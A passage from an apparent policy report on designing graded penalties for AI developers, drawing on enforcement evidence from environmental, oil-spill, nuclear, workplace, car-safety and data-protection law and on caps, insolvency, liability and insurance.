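To measure this effect, the researchers modelled each factory as repeatedly deciding whether to invest in cleaner equipment, knowing how the regulator would respond to its record. They couldn't observe what investments, fines and the high-priority label cost each factory, so they drew up a fixed list of possible factory types with different costs, worked out how each type would behave, and found the mixture of types that best matched the real records. The sample was 107,705 factories, according to Figueiredo's summary of the study.

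The researchers used the fitted model to predict what factories would do without escalation. If the EPA collected the same total in fines but stopped escalating them, pollution damage would rise by 164%. To prevent that rise without escalation, the EPA would need to increase fines by 519%. The model also indicates that the high-priority label itself burdens most factories.

These effects are large, but they are predictions about a system that nobody observed, and they depend on factories understanding the rules and planning ahead as the model assumes. The study also doesn't isolate marginal deterrence. Factories in the model choose when to invest, not between minor and severe violations, and the high-priority label combines a factory's record with the seriousness of its violations. The study supports raising penalties for repeat violations, as with the tripled caps in New York and Illinois,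 at least for faults that a company can repair after its first fine.

### Inspecting the worst polluters in India

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with an Indian state's environmental regulator. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of industrial plants and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. Unlike the studies of American sentencing laws, this experiment used random assignment, so any later difference between the groups should be due to the extra inspections.

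The regulator carried out the programme as planned. Pande (2014), one of the researchers, reports that plants in the programme were more than twice as likely as other plants both to be inspected and to be cited for violating pollution standards, but they complied only slightly more often.

This appears to be because the regulator had already been choosing its targets well. Half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. An earlier version of the paper by Duflo and colleagues estimates that the costs of regulation fell largely on extreme polluters. Random inspections were less likely to reach those plants, and the average random inspection cost a plant about half as much as a normal one. A second visit does little to deter a plant that is slightly over the limit if neither visit is likely to lead to a serious penalty.

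Duflo and colleagues used a model to estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. They also found that the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further, which supports Bond and Hagerty's case for better information.

In this system, the expected penalty rose steeply with severity because both inspections and costly sanctions were concentrated on the worst polluters. That is a form of marginal deterrence, but the experiment didn't test it directly, because it changed how often plants were inspected and didn't compare a steep penalty schedule with a flat one. The threefold difference could arise because targeted inspections persuade severe polluters to become moderate ones, or because the dirtiest plants have more pollution to cut. The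 results suggest a drawback to concentrating penalties on the worst offenders, since plants with moderate violations had little reason to comply even when inspectors came twice as often.

### From factories to AI companies

The weak effects found for criminals don't give much reason to expect the same from AI companies. Someone deciding whether to rob a shop may not know the sentence, may be acting on impulse, and may care little whether a long prison term is a year longer. A large developer has lawyers who can read the penalty schedule and weeks or months to plan a release. In this respect it is more like a factory deciding whether to replace its equipment.

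But the EPA has regulated factories for decades and fined many of them, so a manager can reasonably estimate what a second violation will cost. AI developers have no such history of enforcement to learn from yet, so their response will depend at first on guesses that the air pollution model can't predict.

The air pollution results apply better to the EU's caps than to California's, because fines were costly to most of the factories Blundell and colleagues studied. California's $1 million cap is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue, and the EU's caps are much larger.

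Escalation is useful when violations recur and the early ones do limited damage, as with late incident reports and poorly maintained monitoring. A developer might well fix its reporting system after a first fine, as the factory repaired its equipment. Escalation is not suited to a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, because the first violation may be the catastrophe. The penalty for that kind of risk has to be high the first time, and the air pollution study provides no evidence on how companies respond to penalties that start high.

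A regulator can learn less from the average response to penalties when there are only a few companies. If fines lead 60% of factories to invest in cleaner equipment, total pollution falls fairly predictably. With five leading AI developers, the result may depend on whether one of them takes a particular risk, and a regulator can't use a study of thousands of factories to estimate how a few competitors will respond to one another.

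Because the AI industry is small, a regulator could inspect every leading developer regularly, whereas the Indian regulator had to choose which plants to visit. The AI regulator would still have to decide which models, tests and safeguards to examine at each company. Inspectors can measure the smoke from a factory's chimney, but they may need weeks of testing to find out how dangerous a missing safeguard is. If poor information limited enforcement in India, it will probably limit AI enforcement more.

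## How have regulators in other industries graded their penalties?

Regulators in older industries have based penalties on the amount of harm, the risk a violation created, the company's culpability or the legal duty it breached. American law on oil spills comes closest to the economists' advice, because its maximum penalty rises with every barrel that reaches the water. The US nuclear regulator grades violations by risk, but its fines are rare and small. In American workplace and car safety law, a death doesn't raise the maximum civil fine. EU data protection law has two tiers of fines, and regulators have published a method for grading them within each tier. Settlements, discounts and caps have changed the results in all five systems, and there is little direct evidence that grading led companies to commit less harmful violations.

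### Oil spills

Congress set the current structure of the Clean Water Act's oil-spill penalties in 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 257,000 barrels off Alaska. The owner or operator of a leaking ship or well could owe up to $1,000 per barrel even if it was not at fault, or up to $3,000 if gross negligence or wilful misconduct caused the spill. Adjusted for inflation, the maximums are $2,364 and $7,093 (eCFR, *Statutory civil monetary penalties, as adjusted for inflation, and tables*). The total has no upper limit, so a company that has already spilled a million barrels still risks a larger penalty if it spills another barrel.

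In April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out under the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Explosions killed 11 people, and oil flowed for nearly three months. The maximum civil penalty under the Clean Water Act was then $1,100 per barrel spilled, or $4,300 if the spill resulted from gross negligence or willful misconduct, so BP's penalty depended on how much oil had escaped and how culpable the company was.

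Nobody had measured the flow, so the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2015) heard expert estimates, which ranged from 2.4 million to 6 million barrels. One dispute was over how easily the rock around the oil compresses. BP relied on laboratory tests, but the government objected that these covered only three rock samples and that BP had used a figure nearly twice as high during the emergency. The court settled on 4 million barrels, then subtracted the 810,000 that crews had collected before the oil touched seawater, leaving 3.19 million. The government had argued for 4.19 million and BP for 2.45 million, a difference worth about $7.5 billion at the higher rate.

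BP had a financial reason to limit the harm even after the blowout, because the penalty is based only on oil that reaches the water. Each barrel the company collected lowered its maximum penalty by up to $4,300, or about $3.5 billion for all 810,000 barrels.

The court had already found BP grossly negligent. BP argued that the inflation adjustments were invalid and that the maximum was still $3,000 per barrel, but the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order [As to the Maximum CWA Per-Barrel Civil Penalty]* (2015) confirmed the $4,300 rate. At that rate, BP's maximum penalty was about $13.7 billion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP could be fined up to $13.7 billion for Macondo spill* (2015). Without gross negligence, the maximum would have been $3.5 billion.

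BP then settled for $20.8 billion, including a Clean Water Act penalty of $5.5 billion plus interest, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP*. The penalty was about $1,724 per barrel, or 40% of the maximum. McGill's *U.S. Urges Final Approval Of $20B BP Oil Spill Pact* reports that BP would pay the settlement over 16 years and could not deduct the civil penalty from its taxes.

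Three other companies also paid penalties for the same 3.19 million barrels.

| Company | Role | Penalty | Per barrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | operator and 65% owner of the well | $5.5 billion | $1,724 |
| Transocean | owner of the rig | $1 billion | $313 |
| Anadarko | 25% owner of the well | $159.5 million | $50 |
| MOEX | 10% owner of the well | $90 million | $28 |

Anadarko's penalty was the only one set by a judge, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2015) explains how he chose the amount. The law lists eight factors, including the seriousness of the spill, the violator's economic benefit, its culpability and its efforts to limit the damage. The judge found that seriousness favoured the maximum of $3.5 billion but Anadarko's lack of fault favoured the minimum. He gave more weight to the lack of fault and set the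 penalty at 4.5% of the maximum, because he saw little need to punish or deter a co-owner that had not run the well.

BP paid more than 30 times as much per barrel as Anadarko, mainly because it was more culpable. This difference is consistent with marginal deterrence, since Anadarko had little control over how much oil escaped. The judge thought a substantial penalty might still make passive investors choose their operators more carefully. He also wrote that BP's efforts to limit the damage would probably have earned it "a significant reduction" if its case had gone to judgment, so BP's 60% discount may not have come entirely from bargaining.

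In an earlier case, Citgo spilled about 54,000 barrels after skipping maintenance to save money. A court fined it $6 million, or about $111 per barrel. An appeals court cancelled the fine because the lower court had estimated Citgo's economic benefit at anywhere from $719 to $83 million. If the true figure was near $83 million, Citgo would have profited from the violation even after paying the fine.

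The per-barrel penalty applies only once oil reaches the water. A company that drills without a required safeguard but has no spill owes nothing under this provision, although it may violate other rules. California's vetoed SB 1047 had much the same gap.

The case also doesn't show that the penalty changed how companies drill. Even without a per-barrel penalty, BP had reasons to stop the leak, including damages claims, criminal liability and the loss of the oil. It paid $8.1 billion for damage to natural resources, more than the civil penalty, and had already agreed to pay $4 billion in a criminal case.

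### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) penalizes companies for creating danger even when no accident follows. Its enforcement policy has four severity levels. In the version in force before a February 2026 revision, Level I violations were those that "resulted in or could have resulted in" serious consequences for safety or security. Level II covered significant consequences, Level III moderate ones, and Level IV less serious violations that were still more than minor.

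NRC staff choose a level based on the violation's actual and potential consequences, whether it interfered with the agency's oversight, and whether it was wilful. The level for failing to report a problem depends on how significant the problem was, so concealing a dangerous fault counts as more than a paperwork lapse.

Under the policy's rules on protected information, a violation can move between levels. Suppose a company leaves papers describing part of a plant's security plan in the wrong room. The room is locked, only a known group of people uses it, the company records who enters, and there is no evidence that anyone has read the papers. If the company discovers the mistake within 13 days, the violation is Level IV. From day 14, it is Level III. If the room was open and an unauthorised person read the papers, the violation is Level III for the first 13 days and Level I after that.

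These boundaries give a company a reason to check its rooms at least every two weeks, but after day 14, further delay doesn't raise the level. An AI regulator could similarly grade a developer's failure to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The base fine depends on the severity level and on how hazardous the company's operations are. For most Level I to III violations, the NRC then adjusts it according to how the company responded.

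| | Company corrected the problem well | Company did not |
|---|---|---|
| Company deserves credit for finding it | no fine | base fine |
| Company does not deserve credit for finding it | base fine | double the base fine |

For a company's first Level III violation in about two years, the NRC considers only how well the company corrected the problem, unless the violation was wilful. Either way, the adjustment can lead to a smaller fine for a more severe violation. A company that finds a Level I violation and fixes it well may pay nothing, while one that neglects a less severe Level III violation pays at least the base fine. The NRC can change the fine if it doesn't reflect the case's safety significance. The discount weakens the incentive to avoid a severe violation, but it gives a company a strong reason to stop one before it causes harm.

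The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) fines companies far less than the law allows. NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) keeps the maximum at $372,240 per violation per day. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026), the agency took 71 actions over more serious violations in 2025, and 79% ended in a notice without a fine. It proposed 12 fines totalling $203,400, less than the maximum for one violation on one day. NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* lists 14 proposed fines for 2024, totalling $188,000. NRC's *News Releases* (2025) include proposed fines of $36,000 for Metro Cardiovascular Diagnostics and $9,000 for the aluminium manufacturer Alcoa.

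None of the 2025 fines was against a reactor. The NRC grades most violations at reactors by colour, from green for the least significant through white and yellow to red. For many findings, its staff estimate how much the fault raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million is green, and an increase of more than one in 10,000 is red. The NRC normally fines violations graded this way only if they had actual consequences. Worse findings lead to more inspections instead, and the NRC can order a dangerous reactor to shut down.

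A shutdown can cost much more than a fine. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) graded the finding red, the most serious grade, and in 2005 proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest at the time. By then the plant had lost two years of electricity sales, because it could not restart until the NRC was satisfied with the repairs.

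*NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, from Nuclear Engineering International, says that 90 of the country's 95 reactors were in the highest performance category for 2025. The NRC also regards the large share of notices without fines as a good sign, because it suggests that companies are finding and fixing problems themselves. But a lenient regulator would also issue a large share of notices without fines, and reactor owners have their own reasons to protect equipment worth billions of dollars. These figures can't separate the effect of graded penalties from the effects of leniency or owners' self-interest.

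*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-24-0009* (2025) argues that severity levels should match risk as closely as possible. The levels affect penalties only when inspectors find violations. According to Morgan Lewis, the commission has approved changes to reactor oversight that cut resources for safety inspections by about 38% and for security inspections by 50%. If inspectors miss more violations as a result, expected penalties will fall even though the severity levels stay the same.

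### Workplace safety

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can fine an employer up to $16,550 for a "serious" violation, one with a substantial probability of causing death or serious physical harm. The maximum is the same for a violation that is not serious. If the violation is wilful or repeated, the maximum rises tenfold to $165,514. These 2025 amounts still apply because the Department of Labor (2026) could not make its annual inflation adjustment after a government shutdown interrupted the collection of price data.

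A worker's death does not raise the maximum civil fine that OSHA can impose. In November 2008, a crowd of shoppers trampled a temporary worker to death at a Walmart store on Long Island. OSHA proposed a fine of $7,000, which was then the maximum for a serious violation. If an employer's wilful violation of a safety standard kills someone, prosecutors can bring criminal charges, but a first offence is a misdemeanour with a maximum prison sentence of six months.

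OSHA considers the gravity of a violation when it sets a fine below the maximum. It then reduces many fines because the employer is small, acted in good faith or has a clean record. Cutting two fines by the same percentage preserves their ratio but reduces the dollar difference between them, and marginal deterrence depends on that difference. For example, if fines of $5,000 and $15,000 both fall by 60%, the severe violation costs the employer only $4,000 more than the minor one, instead of $10,000.

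OSHA can impose much larger total fines by counting violations separately. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in March 2005, OSHA fined the company about $21.3 million for more than 300 violations, most of them at the $70,000 maximum for a wilful violation. The total grew with the number of unsafe conditions that inspectors could document, and the same violations could have brought the same fine if nobody had died.

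The refinery's later history is evidence that the record fine did not strongly affect BP's conduct. In 2009, OSHA proposed another $87.4 million in fines, mostly for repairs it said BP had failed to complete after the explosion. BP disputed the claim but agreed in 2010 to pay $50.6 million to settle that part of the case. BP had not fixed everything OSHA wanted after the record fine, although the refinery might have been more dangerous without it.

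### Car safety

American law requires a carmaker to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days of identifying a safety defect. General Motors (GM) took about a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch, which could slip out of position while the car was moving, turn off the engine and disable the airbags. In May 2014, GM admitted that it had not reported the defect on time and paid a $35 million civil penalty.

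GM's $35 million penalty in the ignition-switch case was the most the law allowed. The maximum was $7,000 per violation, and each vehicle could count as a separate violation, but the total for a related series of violations could not exceed $35 million. A manufacturer could reach that cap with 5,000 vehicles. GM's recall covered about 2.6 million, so almost all of the affected cars added nothing to the maximum penalty.

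The cap also didn't depend on the number of deaths. GM had linked 13 deaths to the switch when it signed the agreement with NHTSA, and a compensation fund later accepted claims for 124. The company's 2013 revenue was about $155 billion, or $35 million roughly every two hours.

In January 2015, Honda paid $70 million for failing to report 1,729 deaths and injuries and for leaving out other information about possible defects. NHTSA treated these as two series of violations and imposed the maximum penalty for each. GM had concealed a deadly defect but paid half as much, because NHTSA counted its failure to report the defect as a single series. When each series has its own cap, the way a regulator groups violations can affect the total penalty more than how dangerous the violations are.

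At the end of 2015, Congress tripled the maximum civil penalties for carmakers to $21,000 per violation and $105 million for a related series of violations. Inflation adjustments have since raised the limits to about $27,900 and $139 million. Because both limits rose in proportion, the total penalty still stops rising at about 5,000 vehicles. A carmaker that hides a defect in 10,000 cars therefore faces the same maximum as one that hides the same defect in 10 million.

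Carmakers recalled nearly 64 million vehicles in the United States in 2014, more than twice the previous record. GM's $35 million civil penalty probably explains little of the increase, because the GM case also led to hearings in Congress, a criminal investigation and many lawsuits, and the agreement with NHTSA put GM's recall decisions under close supervision. In 2015, GM agreed to pay $900 million to resolve the criminal case, more than 25 times the civil penalty.

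### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has two tiers of fines. The lower tier is capped at €10 million or 2% of turnover, whichever is higher, and includes failures to secure personal data or report a leak. The upper tier is capped at €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher, and covers breaches of the law's basic principles, people's rights over their data and the rules on sending data abroad. Security is also one of the basic principles, so the same leak can fall into either tier, depending on which provision the regulator uses.

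In 2023, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national authorities, adopted guidelines for setting fines. Under these guidelines, an authority first grades the seriousness of the violation as low, medium or high, then picks a starting amount from the range for that grade. The ranges for a company with a turnover of €20 billion are as follows.

| Seriousness | Share of the cap | Lower tier | Upper tier |
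|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–10% | up to €40 million | up to €80 million |
| Medium | 10–20% | €40–80 million | €80–160 million |
| High | 20–100% | €80–400 million | €160–800 million |

The authority can reduce the starting amount for smaller companies. It then adjusts for the company's record, cooperation and steps to limit the damage, and checks that the fine is below the cap and proportionate. Most of the range applies to highly serious violations, so the authority can distinguish a bad violation from a much worse one. Seriousness also depends on whether the company acted intentionally, so the grade combines severity with culpability, which is the difficulty Raskolnikov describes.

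The GDPR also caps the total fine when a company breaches several provisions through the same or linked uses of data. The total can't exceed the maximum for the most serious breach, so a further linked violation may add nothing to the fine.

In May 2023, Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States without adequate protection. This was the largest GDPR fine until then, but only about a quarter of the maximum for a company with Meta's turnover. The Irish authority had proposed no fine, because it thought an order to stop the transfers was enough. Other national authorities, applying the same law to the same facts, objected, and the European Data Protection Board instructed the Irish authority to impose a fine with a starting amount between 20% and 100% of the maximum.

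Ireland's other fines against Meta allow a rough comparison of severity within one company. In 2024, it fined Meta €91 million for storing users' passwords in readable form, although it had no evidence of misuse. Later that year, it fined Meta €251 million for a breach that had exposed about 29 million accounts worldwide. The fine for the breach was larger than the one for the passwords, as marginal deterrence requires. The fine for the data transfers was far larger than either because the transfers were systematic and lasted for years, even though they involved no theft.

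Fines against different companies are harder to compare. In 2025, Ireland fined TikTok €530 million, mainly for transferring data to China. In January 2026, France fined the telecoms companies Free and Free Mobile a total of €42 million after attackers accessed data on about 24 million subscriber contracts. The difference reflects the companies' turnovers and may also reflect how the authorities judged the violations.

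Fines can also shrink before they become final. In 2019, when the GDPR still applied in Britain, Britain's data protection authority announced that it intended to fine British Airways £183 million for a breach that exposed the data of more than 400,000 customers. The final fine in 2020 was £20 million. The authority made only £4 million of the reduction because of the pandemic.

The Meta case provides little evidence about whether the GDPR changes conduct. Meta was still appealing the decision when the EU and the United States agreed on a new framework, which made the transfers lawful again before the deadline to stop them. The violation therefore ended even though the fine had not led Meta to keep the data in Europe.

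### Which measures of severity suit AI?

The five laws differ most in what can raise the maximum fine and what can't.

| Law | Raises the maximum | Does not raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Oil spills | more barrels, gross negligence | danger that causes no spill |
| Nuclear power | more violations, more days | a higher severity level, which raises only the base fine |
| Workplace safety | wilfulness, repetition, more violations | deaths and injuries |
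| Car safety | more vehicles, up to 5,000 | deaths, or vehicles beyond 5,000 |
| Data protection | a more important duty, higher turnover | more people affected |

Caps determined the fines for Walmart and GM, while BP settled for 40% of its maximum. In nuclear enforcement, credit for correcting violations eliminates most fines. These results are not necessarily mistakes. A discount for fixing a problem can prevent a disaster, but a fine that stops rising at 5,000 cars gives a carmaker no reason to keep a defect from spreading beyond that number.

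The AI industry most resembles nuclear power in having few companies and rare disasters. A regulator that grades violations only after they cause harm may have nothing to grade for years, and then face a catastrophe that no fine could repair. The NRC avoids this by considering the harm a violation could have caused when it sets the severity level. But NRC staff can estimate the chance of an accident from decades of data on how pumps and valves fail. An AI regulator has no comparable way to calculate how much a missing safeguard raises the chance of a cyberattack or a biological weapon, so it would have to use broader grades based on judgement.

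Counting harm, as oil-spill law does, could work for some AI incidents. If a model breaks into other organisations' computers, investigators can often establish how many systems it entered and for how long. The Macondo case suggests that a court can settle on a number even when experts disagree widely. A charge for each system or hour would also give a developer a reason to stop the model quickly, as the charge per barrel gave BP a reason to collect oil. Counting harm would not help with a dangerous model that has not yet hurt anyone.

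Data protection authorities regulate the companies most similar to those an AI regulator would oversee, including Meta, which develops AI. The harm is also hard to value in money, since few people can say how much they lost when their data was transferred from Europe to the United States. Percentage caps and broad grades of seriousness let authorities set large fines without estimating that value. The Irish dispute suggests that an AI regulator using such grades should also publish examples of violations at each level, as the NRC does.

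Workplace safety is a weaker match for AI, because OSHA oversees millions of workplaces where accidents are common. But OSHA's tenfold increase in the maximum penalty for wilful violations would matter for AI, since a developer that omits a safeguard to meet a release date usually does so deliberately. If knowingly filing an incomplete report also counted as wilful, the higher maximum would apply to both violations and give the developer no additional reason to file an incomplete report rather than omit a safeguard.

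## What happens when the largest penalty is smaller than the gain or the harm?

Fines stop creating marginal deterrence once they can't rise with the severity of the violation. The law may cap them, and if the cap is far enough below what a company gains from a severe violation, the company will prefer that violation even when regulators impose the maximum. A company's assets also limit what it can pay. A disaster that costs slightly more than those assets and one that costs a hundred times more would both bankrupt it, so liability gives it no reason to prevent the larger one in particular.

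### A cap below the gain

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €10 billion can gain €50 million from a minor violation or €800 million from a severe one, and the regulator has a 60% chance of catching the developer. In the table, the regulator doesn't punish the minor violation at all, which makes that violation as attractive as possible.

| Fine for severe violation | Expected fine | Net gain, severe | Developer's choice |
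|---|---|---|---|
| €300 million (3% cap) | €180 million | €620 million | severe |
| €700 million (7% cap) | €420 million | €380 million | severe |
| €1.3 billion | €780 million | €20 million | minor |
| €1.4 billion | €840 million | −€40 million | minor |

The expected fine has to exceed the €750 million difference in gains to divert the developer from the severe violation, which requires a fine above €1.25 billion. Making the severe violation unprofitable requires a fine of about €1.33 billion. Both are more than four times the EU's 3% cap. Better detection wouldn't be enough under that cap, because a developer certain to pay the €300 million maximum would still net €500 million from the severe violation.

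If the fine for the severe violation is €1.3 billion, the fine for the minor one has to stay below €50 million, or the developer will go back to the severe one. Under the 3% cap, the developer also has no reason to keep the severe violation from getting worse. General Motors was in the same position once its faulty ignition switches were in more than 5,000 cars.

### Current caps and AI companies' revenue

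A 3% cap equals about 11 days of revenue for any company. The American caps are far smaller. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $81 billion at the end of October 2026. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine, in about six and a half minutes. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion, so OpenAI takes in the same amount in between 10 and 11 minutes.

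The EU calculates its cap from the previous year's turnover, so the cap lags well behind the revenue of a company growing this fast. Anthropic's 2025 sales were about $4.6 billion, by 杨's figures, so a 3% cap would be $138 million, or 15 hours of revenue at October's pace. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. If the relevant year is the one before the decision, the cap for a fine imposed in 2027 will be at least $1 billion. Delaying the decision a few months, into 2027, would then raise the maximum fine more than sevenfold, whatever the violation.

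Anthropic's growth gives a rough estimate of what a month's lead might be worth. Its annualised revenue rose by $10 billion during October, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). If a safeguard would have delayed that growth by a month, skipping it would bring in about $830 million of extra sales for each month the lead lasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives the company's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter as 11%. At that margin, the extra profit would be about $92 million a month, and a lead that lasted nine months would be worth roughly as much as the severe violation in the example.

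With a 60% chance of detection, a $138 million fine has an expected value of $83 million, which is less than one month's profit. A $1 billion fine has an expected value of $600 million, which is more than six months' profit. The EU's cap might therefore deter a developer in one year but not in another.

This estimate could be far too high, because new models didn't cause all of October's growth and a rival might catch up within weeks, or far too low, because a lead may attract customers who stay for years. Anthropic told investors that delaying or restricting a release for more safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

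### Harm greater than the company can pay

Even if legislators abolished every cap on fines, a company could not pay more than it has. Polinsky and Shavell note that if the harm exceeds the offender's wealth, the best available fine is everything the offender owns, and even that deters too little.

Shavell analysed this situation in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages, so it ignores the part of the harm that it can't pay for. For example, suppose a developer with €20 billion in assets can release either of two equally profitable models with different risks.

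| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a disaster | 10% | 5% |
| Harm if it happens | €20 billion | €200 billion |
| Expected harm to society | €2 billion | €10 billion |
| Expected cost to the developer | €2 billion | €1 billion |

The developer prefers model B, although its expected harm is five times greater. If it releases model B, it also has no financial reason to pay for an emergency shutdown system that would cut the harm from €200 billion to €30 billion, because it would go bankrupt either way.

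The largest developers can pay a lot. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz. But EconoTimes reports that the company had also committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, with $70.7 billion due within a year. Victims of a disaster might therefore have to compete with its suppliers for the money. OpenAI was still far from profitable, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). It would probably need new money from investors to pay very large damages, and they might refuse after a disaster.

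Shareholders can lose only the value of their shares. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Law professor Gabriel Weil's Noema essay *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a hypothetical AI system that kills one million people. At $10 million per life, which is close to the values American agencies use, the harm would be $10 trillion. The harm from ten million deaths would be $100 trillion, but the shareholders would lose $2 trillion in either case.

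The liability rule can change the point at which deterrence fails. Suppose a €300 million safeguard would lower the chance of the €200 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. Under strict liability, the developer pays for any harm it causes, even if it took every precaution. The safeguard then saves it 1% of its €20 billion, or €200 million, which is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer won't buy it. Under a negligence rule, a developer that installs the safeguard owes nothing if the disaster happens anyway. The safeguard now saves it 2% of its €20 billion, or €400 million, so the developer buys it. Shavell found that negligence gives companies with limited assets enough incentive to take precautions in more cases than strict liability does, as long as courts can tell which precautions were necessary.

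### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that could have been catastrophic. This would make developers pay for catastrophic risk while they are still solvent. The extra damages would represent the expected harm for which no court could collect damages.

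Suppose a type of model has a 5% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and its developer can pay at most $50 billion. The developer could not pay the remaining $950 billion of the catastrophe's damages, which is an expected shortfall of $950 million (0.1% of $950 billion). Because the smaller accident has only a 5% chance of happening, a court would have to add $19 billion to the damages for it to make up that shortfall. Damages would then rise with the risk a developer created, even when the harm was the same. Another developer whose model caused an identical accident, but had no chance of causing a catastrophe, would pay only the $100 million.

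Current American law doesn't allow this. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his argument, identifies two obstacles. Victims usually have to prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only within narrow limits. Weil would introduce strict liability and loosen those limits, but a legislature might not be able to loosen them enough. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in this example is 190 times the compensation.

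The calculation also depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the court put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01%, it would add only $1.9 billion, but at 1% it would add $190 billion. This developer can't pay that much, so the judgment-proof problem would return.

Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that his proposal deters large disasters only if they are associated with smaller, more likely incidents. If a model works safely for a year and then helps someone release a deadly virus, courts will have had no earlier accident to penalize. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil proposes awarding large punitive damages only where the precautions that prevent the accident would also reduce the catastrophic risk, but courts would then also have to estimate that reduction.

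### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Suppose the developer with €20 billion must insure itself for €100 billion. If the premium equals the insurer's expected payout, the €300 million safeguard lowers the premium by 1% of €100 billion, or €1 billion, so the developer buys the safeguard.

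However, the insurer has to be able to check that the safeguard exists and works. If it charges the same premium either way, the developer saves nothing by installing the safeguard and has even less incentive to do so than without insurance, because the insurer now pays the damages. Insurance also gives the developer no more reason to avoid a €200 billion disaster than a €100 billion one.

Insurers may not be willing or able to sell that much cover. Anthropic warned in its filing that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company added that insurers may lack the expertise. The lack of expertise could be the more serious problem, since an insurer that can't judge the risk can't reward a safer developer with a lower premium.

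American nuclear law offers a partial solution. Each reactor owner buys about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the owners contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. AI developers could pool their risks in the same way, and each would then have a reason to watch the others. But liability in the nuclear scheme ends when the fund runs out, and there are far fewer leading AI developers than reactors to share the cost.

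### Penalties for individual managers

A penalty for a manager has to outweigh only what that manager gains. In the first example, the company had to face a fine of about €1.33 billion to be deterred. The manager who decides to skip the safeguard might expect a €5 million bonus for meeting the release date. With the same 60% chance of detection, a personal penalty that the manager considers worse than losing about €8.3 million would be enough.

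Fines may deter founders less because they may own a large part of the company. If an early release raises the value of a $2 trillion company by 1%, a founder with a 1% stake gains $200 million. Companies may also reimburse their managers' fines unless the law forbids it. A ban from the industry or a prison sentence avoids this problem.

Prison costs the state money and harms the person who serves the sentence. Polinsky and Shavell therefore favour prison sentences only for people who fail to meet a standard of behaviour. If the standard is clear and the sentence is long enough, people will meet the standard and nobody will go to prison. In AI development, the standard is often unclear. Dozens of people may contribute to a decision to release a model, and the prosecutor has to show which of them knew that a safeguard was missing. The threat of prison could also discourage careful people from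 taking responsibility for safety.

Penalties on individuals restore marginal deterrence only if they rise with the severity of the violation. Even a well-graded scale ends at life imprisonment, but few managers would consider a violation that might bring a sentence close to that maximum.

### Loss of market access

A suspension of sales, like an EU order to withdraw a model, can cost a developer more than a capped fine, and a regulator can make the suspension longer for more severe violations. The developer with a turnover of €10 billion would lose more than €1.25 billion in revenue over 46 days without any sales. Much of that would be lost profit, because a developer can't quickly cut its costs. For example, some of Anthropic's computing contracts require it to pay even if it uses less capacity. But if the EU accounts for a fifth of the developer's sales, a suspension limited to the EU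 would have to last about 228 days to cost it as much revenue.

A suspension also hurts customers. A hospital or software company that relies on a model may be unable to switch quickly, which would make a regulator reluctant to suspend a widely used model for long. The developer of such a model might therefore reasonably expect leniency.

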